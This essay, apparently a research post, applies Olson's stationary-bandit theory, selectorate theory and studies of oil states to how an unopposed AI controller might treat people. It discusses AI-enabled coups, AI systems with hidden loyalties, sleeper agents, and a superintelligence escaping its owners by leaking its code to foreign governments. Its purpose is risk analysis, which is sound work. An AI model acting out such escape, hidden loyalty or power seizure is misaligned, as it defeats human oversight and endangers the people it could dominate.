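A ruler that could take everyone's farms and mines might still become richer by leaving them with their owners. If it seizes this year's harvest along with the tools and seed, there will be little to seize next year, whereas people will keep planting if it takes only part of each harvest. This gives even an unopposed ruler a selfish reason to treat people tolerably. The reason holds even if the ruler neither likes nor fears its subjects, but only if they produce something it wants.

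### Bandits who settle down

Olson (1993) traced the idea in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* to his reading about China in the 1920s, when warlords ruled much of the country. One of them, Feng Yu-hsiang, taxed his territory heavily but also used his army to suppress bandits, and defeated a large roving band led by White Wolf. Most people there apparently much preferred Feng to the bandits. This puzzled Olson at first, because Feng robbed them continuously while roving bandits soon moved on.

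Olson argued that a roving bandit has no reason to leave anything behind, because the next gang would take it. People who expect this produce little. A stationary bandit who keeps other thieves out can collect more next year by leaving people more this year. So he takes a regular share, forbids anyone to kill or maim his taxpayers, and pays for public goods that raise their output. Olson compared him to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle, rather than a wolf hunting elk.

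Olson called the ruler's stake in the country's output an "encompassing interest". Suppose people would produce 120 units a year if nobody taxed them, and each percentage point of tax reduces that output by 1.2 units.

| Tax rate | Output | Ruler's revenue | What people keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 120 | 0 | 120 |
| 25% | 90 | 22.5 | 67.5 |
| 50% | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| 75% | 30 | 22.5 | 7.5 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

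A selfish ruler sets the tax at 50 per cent. People are much better off than if the ruler took everything, but they have only a quarter of what they would have without the tax.

The ruler's stake also determines how much it will do for its subjects. At a tax rate of 50 per cent, it gets back half of what a new road adds to output, so it will build the road only if the road adds at least twice its cost. At the same rate, it would divert a river to cool its data centres if it gained 10 and farmers lost crops worth 15, because its share of their loss would be only 7.5.

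McGuire and Olson (1998), in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule*, treated the theory more formally and compared autocrats with ruling majorities. A majority takes less because it also earns income in the economy it taxes. In the example above, a ruling group that earned a third of the people's income would do best with a tax of 25 per cent. If it earned half or more, it would not tax the others for its own benefit. A controller living on the output of its own machines would earn no income from the economy it taxed, so it would have no reason to go below 50 per cent.

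### Short reigns and bad rulers

An autocrat who expects to lose power within a year has little reason to protect next year's tax revenue. Olson argued that such a ruler gains by seizing any asset worth more than the tax it would yield before he loses power, and by refusing to pay his debts. In the extreme case, he behaves like a roving bandit. Subjects therefore had a selfish reason to want their king to live long and to care about the son who would succeed him.

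No judge can overrule an autocrat, so even a long-lived one has trouble persuading people that their property is safe, and they invest less. Olson found no long, unbroken line of absolute rulers who all respected property and contracts. A controller might be more secure than any of these rulers and so have reason to plan further ahead, but courts would be even less able to constrain it.

Some secure rulers have also badly damaged their own tax base. In Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006), the economist Tyler Cowen doubts that a stationary bandit is much better than a roving one. Olson's theory treats the ruler much like a profit-maximising business, and Cowen offers Stalin and Mao as counterexamples. Both held power for decades, and their policies helped cause famines that killed millions of the peasants who fed their countries.

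Olson knew that rulers want more than comfort. He thought the greatest social costs of autocracy came from their desire for military power, prestige and territory, and noted how much of the Soviet Union's output went to satisfying its dictators. But such a ruler still wants revenue to pay for armies. Cowen's examples are a bigger problem for Olson's theory of the stationary bandit, because they suggest that a ruler may pursue a political aim even when it makes the country poorer. The theory may therefore fit a calculating AI better than a human being.

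### A superintelligence that wants zinc

*Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2026) applies Olson's theory to an AI that is far more capable than people and gives their welfare no weight. The AI wants to make paperclips and needs zinc, which people own. Thompson starts with people in a fairly strong position, then weakens that position in stages.

At first, people can punish the AI for stealing, but they will do so only if it costs them less than letting the theft go. Suppose the theft does 10 units of damage. If recovering the zinc and punishing the AI would cost 6 units, the AI expects punishment and buys the zinc. If it would cost 15, the AI steals, however severe the punishment would be. Thompson expects people to tolerate some thefts for this reason, as societies already tolerate some crime.

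Thompson then considers an AI that is too strong to punish but has equally strong neighbours. If it takes everything, people will move some of their production to a neighbour's territory, so it may prefer to take less and keep that production in its own. Thompson calls this competition a "market for theft". A controller with no rivals wouldn't face it. Even where there are rivals, people can't move some kinds of production, such as mining.

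Next, Thompson removes the neighbours. The AI can now do as it likes, and three quantities matter:

- S is what it gets in the first year if it seizes everything.
- s is what it gets in each later year after the seizure, when people have less reason to work.
- T is what it gets each year if it taxes people and leaves them enough to keep producing.

Buying the zinc is worse for the AI than any of these, so it never trades. If its discount factor is δ, taxing forever is worth T/(1 − δ), and seizing everything is worth S + δs/(1 − δ). Taxing is at least as good if

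T/(1 − δ) ≥ S + δs/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives T ≥ S − δS + δs, which we can rearrange as

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

Suppose S is 100, T is 40 and s is 10. The condition is then 90δ ≥ 60, so δ must be at least 0.67. Seizing everything gets the AI 60 more than taxing in the first year and 30 less in every later year. At δ = 0.9, taxing is worth 400 and seizing 190, but at δ = 0.5, taxing is worth 80 and seizing 110.

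Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient, because it has no natural lifespan and can keep copies of itself. If so, designers who try to make an AI safer by making it care only about the near future could give it a reason to steal. A human controller is mortal but may care about what their children will inherit, and a company or state can outlast its leaders.

Even a patient controller may prefer to seize everything if its own economy is growing very fast. Suppose its machines can double whatever it owns in a year. A unit seized today becomes two next year, so a unit of next year's tax is worth only half a unit now. The controller would then act as if its discount factor were at most 0.5, even if it cared about the future as much as the present. In the example, seizing everything becomes the better choice once the controller can earn more than 50 per cent a year on what it takes,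 unless the tax grows quickly too. Thompson's model doesn't include this kind of growth.

Thompson also suggests that the AI might limit its own power, for example by fixing a maximum tax, because people would invest more if they felt safe. If the extra investment raised yearly tax revenue from 40 to 50, the AI would need a discount factor of only 0.56 to prefer taxing to taking everything. But Olson's point about judges applies here too, since people would have to trust a promise that nobody could enforce.

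The same reasoning applies to slavery. Thompson argues that a patient AI that enslaved people would have reason to feed them, educate them and keep them healthy, as long as this raised their output. It follows that the AI would have no such reason to look after anyone too old or too ill to work.

### Paying in advance

In Thompson's last case, the AI has only one chance to take anything, perhaps because many AIs have insecure claims on the same zinc. If people produce a surplus, the AI will steal all of it. They therefore produce only enough for themselves, which is too little to be worth stealing. The AI can either ignore them or pay them in advance for zinc.

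Suppose the zinc will be worth 20 to the AI after subtracting the price, and the AI could gain 12 now by ignoring people and doing something else. The AI pays for the zinc in advance if its discount factor is at least 12/20 = 0.6. People then deliver, because otherwise the AI would take what little they have. Thompson adapted this case from the economist Peter Leeson's work on banditry in west central Africa shortly before colonial rule.

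The AI's reason to tax people instead of taking everything depends on their being able to stop working. They couldn't stop if the AI could force them to work, and stopping would give them no leverage if its machines could do the same work more cheaply. Refusing to work also can't protect what already exists. Miners could refuse to produce more zinc, for example, but the AI could still take the mine.

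### When the land is worth more than the tax

Thompson concludes that people face the worst outcome only if they can't punish the AI, can't escape it, and can't rely on its patience. In the taxation case, this conclusion depends on T being greater than s, so that a ruler who seizes everything loses income in every later year. That assumption is reasonable if most of the income comes from people's work, but it may be wrong if the ruler has machines that can use the land.

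Suppose farmers grow 10 units of food a year and need 6 to stay alive. A ruler can take at most 4 from them every year. If it drives them out instead, it gets 70 in the first year from their stores, equipment and timber. After that, its machines produce 5 a year from the land, after costs. With S = 70, T = 4 and s = 5, the condition for taxing becomes 65δ ≥ 66. No discount factor below 1 satisfies this, because seizing the land puts the ruler 66 ahead in the first year and 1 ahead in every later year.

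A more patient ruler now has more reason to drive the farmers out, because it puts more weight on the extra unit it will collect every year. The ruler would still prefer to tax them if expulsion were expensive enough. It would have to cost at least 75 at a discount factor of 0.9, and at least 165 at 0.99.

Thompson argues in a footnote that comparative advantage would leave people with work to tax. On this account, the AI would leave the zinc to people because its computing power could be more useful elsewhere, such as in designing tiny machines. But work that is worth taxing may still be worth less than the land it occupies.

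Thompson also considers a self-sufficient AI that has no interest in what people own. It would have little reason to steal, though it might still harm people while pursuing its goals. Thompson argues that even an indifferent superintelligence may have an incentive to treat people well. For instance, a patient AI that taxes people would limit the damage from pollution to protect its revenue. An AI that collected nothing from them would not have this reason. A controller that needs nobody's work may also care a great deal about land and minerals, which makes it more like the ruler in the farming example.

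Olson described a case in which people who were useless as subjects were left in peace. Hunter-gatherers had little or no reason to conquer their neighbours or keep slaves, because a captive produced too little beyond his own food to justify the effort of guarding him. But a band that drove its neighbours away would have had to hunt on the extra land itself, whereas a controller of transformative AI could send machines. In Olson's comparison of rulers to ranchers, the controller could be like a rancher who can earn more by growing wheat and so has no reason to keep cattle.

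### Rulers who live on oil

No ruler has yet been able to do without other people's work. Governments that get most of their revenue from oil come closest, because a small workforce, often including many foreigners, can produce it. If rulers treat people well mainly to protect their tax revenue, these governments should have less reason to do so.

The political scientist Michael Ross reported in *The Oil Curse* (2012) that oil-producing countries were about 50 per cent more likely than others to have autocratic rulers. This doesn't show that oil was the cause, because countries with oil may differ from those without it in their history, neighbours or religion. Autocracy could also make a country more dependent on oil, for example if a dictator frightened away investors in every other industry.

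Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo tried to avoid these problems in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They followed each country over time, rather than comparing countries such as Saudi Arabia and Denmark, and asked whether it became less democratic as it came to rely more on oil and minerals. This removes the effect of characteristics of a country that never change. The study used data from 1800 to 2006 and reached a conclusion similar to that of their 2008 draft, which found that dependence on these resources was not associated with weaker democracy or with less complete transitions to it.

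Andersen and Ross replied that the relationship had changed during those two centuries. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the income from oil in developing countries. Governments then took a larger share, and Andersen and Ross argued that from about 1980 oil did make autocracies less likely to become democracies. If they are right, the effect of oil depends on whether the ruler controls the income, as in the argument about AI. But they proposed the later starting date after seeing the results for the whole period, so their claim would be more convincing if independent data showed the same change.

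Researchers also measure democracy in different ways. Some score countries on a scale, while others only classify each country as a democracy or not. Oil could affect one measure without affecting the other.

Even the studies that find a harmful effect don't show that rulers with oil want to get rid of their people. Several Gulf monarchies give their citizens free health care and collect almost no income tax. In Thompson's terms, T is close to zero for these rulers, but they would also gain almost no extra income by driving people out, because most of the population doesn't live on the oilfields. Oil rulers also need soldiers, engineers and foreign customers. The evidence is therefore more relevant to whether rulers have to listen to their subjects than to whether they would be better off without them.

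People who do live on top of the oil appear to be in more danger. *No Extraction without Representation* compares regions by where sedimentary basins, the rock formations in which oil occurs, are located. Politicians can influence where drilling happens, but they can't move the basins, so differences in conflict between these regions are less likely to be an effect of politics. The study finds that oil production greatly raises the risk of armed conflict over secession, especially where the oil lies in populated areas. The risk rises significantly if ethnic minorities live there. It finds no similar link with civil wars over control of the central government.

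This supports the idea that valuable land can bring its inhabitants into conflict with their ruler, but it doesn't show how a one-sided conflict would end. A secessionist war requires inhabitants who can fight, and they might be unable to fight a controller's machines.

### When a ruling group gains from mass killing

Esteban, Morelli and Rohner (2015), in *Strategic Mass Killings*, model when one group would gain by killing large numbers of another. They predict that mass killings are most likely where:

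- natural resources bring in a lot of income beyond the cost of extracting them;
- the population is polarised between opposing groups;
- institutions constrain how the groups share the resource income;
- labour is not very productive.

A simplified example shows how these conditions can work together. Suppose a country's oil brings in 100 a year, and two groups of equal size must share it in proportion to their numbers. The ruling group gets 70, made up of 50 from the oil and 20 from taxing the other group's work. If it killed the other group, it would get all 100 from the oil. If the taxes brought in 60 instead of 20, the ruling group would have 110 and would lose by killing them. If the taxes stayed at 20 but the oil brought in only 30, it would have 35 with the other group and 30 without them.

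Their full model also covers the decision to fight, which this example leaves out. They tested its predictions by comparing countries and then ethnic groups, and both comparisons supported a role for oil, gas and diamonds in mass killings. Comparing ethnic groups helps because groups in the same country share a government and much of their history. Mass killings are rare, however, so most countries with oil or diamonds would not have one even if these resources greatly increased the risk.

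This is the closest historical evidence for the more pessimistic version of the argument about AI, since it links violence both to wealth that doesn't depend on the victims' work and to work that is worth little. But unlike a single actor in control of transformative AI, the rulers in the data had armed opponents and needed other people to do the killing.

The incentive to kill the other group also depends heavily on whether the ruling group has to share. If the ruling group in the example could keep all the oil income, it would have 120 with the other group alive and 100 without it. A controller whom nobody could force to share would likewise gain nothing by killing people who paid any tax and occupied no land it wanted. The incentive is stronger for a group that has nearly won control but expects an election, a treaty or pressure from abroad to force it to share the proceeds.

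## Whether a ruler would still need soldiers, officials and voters

Every ruler so far has needed helpers, and those who ordered mass killings needed other people to carry them out. David Hume wrote in 1741 that a sultan of Egypt or an emperor of Rome could drive his subjects like animals, but had to win over his own guards. A dictator also needs officials to collect taxes and enough workers to keep the country running. Premise 3 therefore requires AI to replace other people's support as well as their labour.

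### How many people a leader has to please

In *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders*, Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues explain a government's policies by the number of people its leader has to please. Their approach, selectorate theory, distinguishes two groups. The selectorate is everyone with a formal say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition is the smallest group whose support the leader needs to stay in power. In a democracy, these are roughly the adult citizens and a majority of the voters. In a one-party state, they might be the party's members and its central committee.

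A leader can reward supporters with private goods, such as cash, jobs or the chance to take bribes, or with public goods, such as clean water. Private rewards cost more when there are more supporters, but a public good costs the same however many people benefit. Leaders with many supporters therefore put more effort into good public policy.

Suppose a leader has 1,000 units of revenue and rules 1,000 people. For 100 units each, the leader could build a water system worth 2 units to each person, roads worth 1, and schools worth 0.5. Every supporter demands benefits worth 3.5, in any mixture of projects and cash. The leader builds the water system only if there are more than 50 supporters, because only then would giving each of them 2 in cash cost more than 100. The leader builds the roads only if there are more than 100 supporters, and the schools only if there are more than 200.

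| Supporters the leader needs | Projects | Cash to supporters | Leader keeps | Each other person gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | Water, roads, schools | 0 | 700 | 3.5 |
| 150 | Water, roads | 75 | 725 | 3 |
| 60 | Water | 90 | 810 | 2 |
| 10 | None | 35 | 965 | 0 |
| 1 | None | 3.5 | 996.5 | 0 |
| 0 | None | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |

Each project benefits the population as a whole by at least five times its cost. As the coalition shrinks from 500 to zero, the leader gains 300 units and the population loses 3,500. Most people have lost everything by the time the leader needs only ten supporters, so AI could seriously harm them without replacing every general.

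With no supporters to please, the leader could still build all three projects and keep 700. Selectorate theory can't predict whether the leader would, because it derives policies from the leader's need to stay in office. The example also leaves out Olson's reason for building roads, that they increase tax revenue.

In the full theory, how much a leader must give supporters depends on what a rival could offer them. If a leader picks 10 supporters from a selectorate of 1,000, anyone who helps a rival into power has perhaps a 1 in 100 chance of being among the next 10. According to an Independent Institute review of *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), the book that sets out the theory, members of a small coalition are loyal because they have so much to lose. Members of a large coalition have less to lose, since they would enjoy the next government's public goods anyway.

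The statistical evidence for the theory is disputed. Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, find the argument appealing but conclude that the original analysis omitted a relevant variable, which biased its results. Some of the apparent effect of coalition size may therefore come from something else, such as other features of democracy. Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita (2023), in *Political Life Cycles*, found that leaders provide fewer public goods and freedoms the longer they rule, though coalition size mattered more. This finding would be worrying if a controller ruled for a very long time. But Smith and Bueno de Mesquita helped create the theory, and no government in any of these studies had a coalition of zero.

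People outside the coalition can still rebel. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change* extends the theory to leaders who face this threat. Such a leader can appease people with more public goods or take away the ones that help them organise, such as freedom of assembly and information. The choice depends partly on where the government gets its money. Censorship makes people less productive, which hurts a leader who taxes their work but hardly matters to one who sells oil. In related work, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith found that leaders were most likely to survive if they needed only a small coalition and had income that didn't depend on their citizens' work, such as oil money or foreign aid. A controller with an automated economy would have both advantages.

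### How AI could replace a ruler's supporters

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar give the most detailed account of how a leader might come to need almost nobody. They consider AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as strategy, weapons research and hacking, and can control robots able to replace soldiers. They think such AI would make coups more likely in three ways.

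An institution's leader might replace its staff with AI systems loyal only to that leader. Human soldiers and officials sometimes refuse an illegal order or tell the public about it, and obedient machines would do neither. Public pressure will probably favor AI systems that follow the law, but leaders will probably also demand obedience, and a war or other crisis could rush the systems into use before anyone had settled whose orders came first. It is also hard to decide in advance what an AI should do when a president and a court disagree about what is legal.

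AI systems might also have hidden loyalties, appearing to serve an army or a ministry while really serving someone else, as a spy does. The authors think an executive at a leading AI company would be best placed to arrange this, especially after replacing the employees who might have noticed.

A few people might have exclusive access to the most capable AI. If it were much better than everyone else's, they could outwit their opponents even while human soldiers and officials kept their jobs. People could keep one another in check if they all had equally good systems.

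Parts of this account rest on evidence. There were more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, and a few battalions were sometimes enough if other units stayed out of the way. In the podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* on AXRP, Davidson explains this with an idea from Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Soldiers want to avoid fighting one another and to be on the winning side, so a coup succeeds if they expect it to. In established democracies, most soldiers expect their colleagues to defend the constitution, and coups are rare. This suggests that the need for human soldiers holds back people who would like to seize power.

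The evidence about AI itself is weaker. Researchers have trained models to act as "sleeper agents", which hide their aims until they have a chance to act, but Forethought acknowledges that such deception was still basic and easy to discover in 2025. Forethought also noted that only three companies had ever led the rankings on one difficult test, as a sign of how concentrated AI development was. Since then, Moonshot AI has topped a leaderboard for coding, so the leading group may have grown.

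The rest is conjecture. All three dangers require AI far more capable than the systems of 2025, and the first two also require governments and armies to use it widely. The scenarios used to illustrate them are invented, and show that the steps fit together but not how likely they are. Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10 per cent and called the figure "very made up". He imagined two necessary steps with a 40 per cent chance each, which gives 16 per cent. He added that the figure should perhaps be higher because either a government or a company might attempt a coup.

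Davidson considers a coup by a company more speculative than one by a president. A president could openly demand obedient AI, but a company would have to hide its AI's loyalty from tests that nobody had yet invented. It might also be impossible to design hundreds of different military systems so that one small group could secretly control them all. American companies have been involved in coups in poorer countries, but Davidson knew of no arms manufacturer that had staged one with its own weapons. One reason is that the weapons needed soldiers, who answered to the state.

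Seizing power takes less automation than governing without other people's help. Davidson gives the example of a coup in Ghana, after which discontent became so widespread that the military returned power to a more democratic government. A ruler with a robot army could suppress protests, but would still need people to run hospitals and grow food unless AI could do that too. Until it could, the ruler would have less to fear from the population than past dictators did, but would depend on people's work just as much.

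A robot army could also be less obedient than a human one if its makers had trained it to refuse illegal orders. Davidson thinks an army obeying only the president would clearly violate the spirit of the American constitution, but he isn't confident that the text forbids one, because it makes the president commander-in-chief and has no provision for robots. Someone would have to settle this question before a controller emerged, since under premise 1 the controller decides which orders the machines refuse.

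### Why the rich gave other people the vote

Ordinary people have also had power over their rulers because they could stop work or revolt. The economist Daron Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson argue that this is why ruling elites in several European countries gave up their monopoly on power. In their theory, which is another case of the commitment problem, people can organise a serious revolt only occasionally. When they do, the elite can promise them a larger share of the country's income, but it will have no reason to keep the promise once the threat has passed. The right to vote is a more convincing offer, because it is hard to take back and gives people a say over taxes even when they can't threaten a revolt.

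Suppose the elite normally leaves ordinary people 20 units a year, but can give them as much as 80 in a year when the people are able to revolt. A successful revolt would bring the people 50 a year from then on and leave the elite with nothing. With a discount factor of 0.9, the revolt is worth 500 to the people. The table shows what they can expect if they accept 80 this year and don't revolt.

| How often people can revolt | Value of accepting temporary concessions | Value of revolting | Result |
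|---|---|---|---|
| Every second year, on average | 530 | 500 | Concessions keep the peace |
| One year in ten, on average | 314 | 500 | People revolt unless they get the vote |

If the vote brings people 55 a year, it is worth 550 to them, so they accept it. The elite keeps the rest of the income and avoids losing everything in a revolt. The elite has to offer the vote when people can seldom revolt, because people who can often revolt can keep collecting concessions without it. But if machines could defeat any revolt, the elite wouldn't have to offer the vote or concessions. People would get even the original 20 only if the elite still wanted their work.

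*Tearing at the Seams?*, a literature review by von Knebel (2026), finds mixed support for this theory. Lord Grey, the prime minister behind Britain's 1832 electoral reform, reportedly said its purpose was "to prevent the necessity of revolution". However, von Knebel doubts that fear of revolt was the main force behind modern democracy, because countries where many citizens own guns are not much more likely to be democratic. Libyans, for example, were fairly well armed but still needed NATO's air power to overthrow Muammar Gaddafi. This objection applies less to Acemoglu and Robinson's theory than to one about guns, since strikes and mass protests can threaten a government without them.

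The review finds more support for two other reasons why elites shared power. One is that they needed large armies, and soldiers with political rights were easier to recruit. European countries passed most of their universal suffrage laws around the time of major wars. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine give a much older example of the link between weapons and power. Only a small elite could afford bronze weapons and chariots, but iron was cheap enough to arm a large part of the population, and power then became less concentrated.

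The other reason is that industry needed educated workers, which made public schooling attractive even to the rich. But an individual factory owner might have waited decades for a small share of the benefit, so it is unclear how much this affected anyone's decisions.

### What automation would change

In a 2021 essay on whether democracy is a fad, the AI researcher Ben Garfinkel argued that it has been rare for most of history and spread with industrialisation, so it might not survive if automation removed the conditions that had favoured it. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine reach a similar conclusion by comparing AI with oil. They argue that AGI would give powerful actors everywhere the same reason to neglect ordinary people that the rulers of resource-rich states already have. Studies of oil and democracy are disputed, so this comparison is only a plausible guess.

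If people stopped working, governments would lose much of their revenue. According to Dorrell's *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?*, taxes on employment provided just over 67 per cent of government revenue in the United States in 2024 and 46 per cent in Britain. A government could tax AI companies instead and pay everyone an income, but it would then have more reason to listen to a few companies and less reason to care whether its citizens were productive.

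Automation could also remove some of democracy's advantages over dictatorship. Von Knebel cites research in which countries that became democratic went on to have about 20 per cent more income per person. Democracies have also tended to win their wars, perhaps partly because they choose them more carefully. Von Knebel thinks the advantage most vulnerable to AI is democracies' ability to handle information. Soviet planners couldn't process enough information to run an economy from the centre, but AI might be able to. A dictator who refused to share power might then give up less prosperity.

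Technology might also help the public. If autonomous weapons became widely available, ordinary people could threaten a government again, and it might have to appease them. Von Knebel points out that terrorists and criminals would also get these weapons.

*By strong default ASI will end liberal democracy* reaches a stronger conclusion without relying on AI taking over anyone's job. It argues that whoever controlled artificial superintelligence (ASI) could defeat all opposition, even if a democracy had built the ASI. If premise 1 is true, voters could remove a controller only with the controller's permission. But whether anyone would end democracy would still depend on what the people in charge wanted and whether they shared control.

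### The same argument between states

*AGI and the structural foundations of democracy and the rule-based international order* (2026) compares trading partners to workers. Countries follow common rules partly because they gain from trade, just as governments share power partly because they gain from people's work. If one country could use AGI to produce almost everything more cheaply than others, it would have less reason to follow those rules. Other countries would still have a comparative advantage in something, but the gain from trading with them could become too small to matter.

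The post distinguishes "maritime" powers, which live by trade and want open seas and shared rules, from "continental" powers, which rely on their own resources. AGI could push a leading country towards the continental strategy, leading it to make separate deals with weaker countries instead of joining lasting alliances. The author calls the post "fairly speculative".

Weaker countries could try to stay useful. The post suggests that the European Union could control some of the bottlenecks in the AI supply chain. In its newsletter, Forethought advises middle powers (influential countries other than the United States and China) to insist on buying the best AI on the same commercial terms as American companies. This would help them keep their economic and military strength while AI improves quickly.

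The comparison between countries and workers best fits countries that have depended on trade and alliances for their safety. A worker whose job disappears can no longer threaten to strike, but a country with nuclear weapons remains dangerous even if nobody wants its exports.

### Why democracy might survive anyway

Democracy may not depend on workers and soldiers as much as these arguments assume. *Democracy isn’t ready for the AI revolution* suggests that industrialisation gave ordinary citizens unusual power over their rulers, but acknowledges that no single theory of what caused democracy is accepted. The power of industrial workers is a hard way to explain why India adopted universal suffrage in 1950, when most of its people were poor farmers.

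Von Knebel also discusses the political scientist Carles Boix's view that the rich accept democracy more readily if they can move their wealth abroad, since voters then can't tax them too heavily. On this view, the effect of AI would depend on whether its owners' wealth was as easy to move as money or as fixed in place as an oilfield. Von Knebel leaves out several other possible causes, including democratic neighbours and earlier experience of political pluralism, partly because they are harder to influence. The review isn't systematic, so it can't show how much each cause contributed.

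Institutions can also outlast the conditions that created them. Norway was already a stable democracy when it discovered large oil reserves in 1969, and it has remained one. Pensioners rarely strike or fight in wars, but politicians court them because they vote. But their votes count only because officials and soldiers would refuse to serve a leader who ignored the result. According to a study that von Knebel cites, democracies that start to become more autocratic avoid a complete breakdown only about a fifth of the time.

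Some physical work might still need people for years after AI could do most office work, and those people could bargain. Dorrell describes how American dockworkers demanded a total ban on automating cranes, gates and lorries. They didn't get it, but they won protection against fully automated equipment. Hollywood screenwriters won limits on the use of AI after a strike of nearly five months. Both groups acted while employers still needed them, and a strike would be much less effective once AI could do their jobs. The economist Daniel Susskind suggests that people may also want to keep humans in some roles on moral grounds, including in politics. That preference would matter only if the controller shared it.

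If a controller needs only a few thousand technicians, that need will mainly protect the technicians. The controller can pay them well and neglect everyone else, like the leader with ten supporters. Other people would benefit only if the technicians bargained on their behalf, as soldiers do when they refuse to fire on a crowd.

The controlling group could also divide. If five executives share control and decisions require three votes, each needs the support of two others. In the past, a faction losing a power struggle could look for allies among the public by offering them rights. That would be pointless if the public had no work, votes or weapons to contribute, and whichever faction controlled the AI could win without outside help.

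The group's members also have reason to distrust one another from the start. Forethought warns that someone who seized power with human help could later replace even the closest allies with AI. An ordinary dictator's generals have some reason to trust his promises because he will still need generals next year, but someone who plans to rely on AI can't make the same promises believable. That could make it harder to recruit the people needed to gain control. Allies who expected to be replaced could refuse to help, or insist that the AI take orders only from several of them together.

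## Whether other people become only a source of risk

A controller that had replaced every worker, soldier and official would still share the world with billions of people. Under Premise 4, these people would keep some power to do harm, even though the controller no longer needed their work. If the strong conclusion is right, this power would be the only thing about them that mattered to the controller. Every decision about other people would then be a decision about security, though the safest decision might still be to leave them alone.

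### How people could still threaten a controller

The greatest danger to a controller would be a second AI as capable as its own. Somebody might steal a copy or build one in secret, perhaps with help from the controller's own AI. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite a suggestion by Lukas Gloor that a superintelligence trying to escape its owners could send its source code to foreign governments with little to lose. It could add building instructions and promise to help them dominate the world.

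An unarmed revolt would be much less dangerous, since under premise 1 the controller's machines could defeat it. Sabotage takes fewer people than a revolt. One technician with access to a cooling system might stop a data centre, so a controller that relied on a single large site would have more to fear than one that used a thousand small sites.

Foreign governments might try sabotage on a larger scale. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose that states deter one another from racing to superintelligence by threatening to disable any project that gets too far ahead. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* replies that nobody would believe the threat. It argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Neither would know enough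 about the other's progress to justify starting a war, and it wouldn't be obvious when to attack. If this is right, a would-be controller has less reason to fear foreign sabotage, and its rivals are less likely to be able to stop it.

A legal claim threatens the controller only if people or machines act on it. A court might rule that the AI belongs to the company's shareholders or to the nation, and the controller could ignore the ruling as long as its technicians and machines did too. But if engineers had trained the AI to obey the law, a single judge could be a greater threat to the controller than mass protests. Moral claims could pose a similar threat if they persuaded the controller's partners or heirs.

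### Herd's argument for attacking first

In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, Herd argues that the threat from other people's AI could make an early attack tempting. He imagines that several groups have AGI that obeys them and can improve itself. Any group could tell its AGI to hide, build factories that build more factories, and keep improving itself until it had a weapon that would win. The AGI could build underground or away from the Earth if hiding on the surface were too risky.

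Herd compares this to a many-player prisoner's dilemma played only once, in which the first to attack probably wins. The groups are in the position of Fearon's gunslingers, except that there are more than two and the number keeps growing.

The risk of an attack depends heavily on the number of groups. Suppose each group has a 2 per cent chance of attacking in a given year, whatever the others do. With nine groups, the chance that at least one attacks is about 17 per cent a year, and with 100 groups it is about 87 per cent. Herd notes that the world has survived its nuclear standoff so far, but with only nine participants.

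A commenter replied that Herd's scenario undermines itself. Herd had said that a "pivotal act", a single decisive step that stops anyone else from building dangerous AGI, would be too difficult or too bloody for the first group to attempt. The commenter argued that an attacker hasn't won if somebody can build another AGI and displace it, so a winning attack must include the power to stop new rivals. Whoever has that power could use it to shut down rival projects without attacking people in general.

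Herd agreed that the same abilities would serve both purposes, but he thought stopping rivals could still be difficult and bloody, so people might put it off until it had become more dangerous. His main worry was that the worst person would move first, because decent people hesitate to risk mass destruction and would not start by telling an AGI to hide and build a robot army.

The commenter seems right about what a winner could do, and Herd's answer is mostly about who the winner would be. His answer gives a reason to fear particular people, but it doesn't mean that every controller would gain from mass killing. After the discussion, Herd concluded that the first groups with AGI would probably try to stop others before it spread. Another commenter doubted even this, because breaking into other people's computers would be plainly illegal for a company, and a government that did it would be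 committing a hostile act against a country whose progress it might be underestimating.

Herd accepted that a plan to share rapidly growing wealth would reduce the urge to attack first. He thought it might keep the peace among a few groups, but not after "teenagers and other malcontents" had AGI.

The risk of a shared disaster may not hold the groups back either. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models a race in which the first side to deploy AGI takes nearly everything, but an AGI that goes wrong ruins both sides. An example shows why the size of the disaster does not affect the decision. Suppose winning is worth 100, each side would lose 1,000 in a disaster, and the chance of disaster is 30 per cent whichever side deploys.

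- Deploying first is worth 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 1,000 = −230.
- Letting the other side deploy first is worth −0.3 × 1,000 = −300.

Each side therefore prefers to deploy, although both would get 0 if neither did. Deploying first leaves a side better off by 70 however bad the disaster, because it would suffer just as much from a disaster its rival caused. But this holds only if each side is sure that the other will deploy, and if the loser gets nothing. If the two sides shared the prize equally, neither would gain by deploying first, though the winner would have to keep a promise to share that nobody could enforce.

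A controller that has already won is no longer in this race. Herd's argument still gives it a reason to stop other people from getting AGI, but it may not have to do anything else to them. One commenter thought it would be enough to control the factories that make the most advanced chips, and to design new chips that stop working unless they regularly receive new permission codes. Herd doubted that the locks would stop skilled engineers working for a state, and pointed out that better algorithms might soon make it possible to build AGI with existing chips. If he is right, the controller would have to watch what people did with ordinary computers, and perhaps watch nearly everyone. Herd mentions encrypted surveillance that might preserve some privacy, but doesn't know whether it is possible.

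### When an attack is worth its cost

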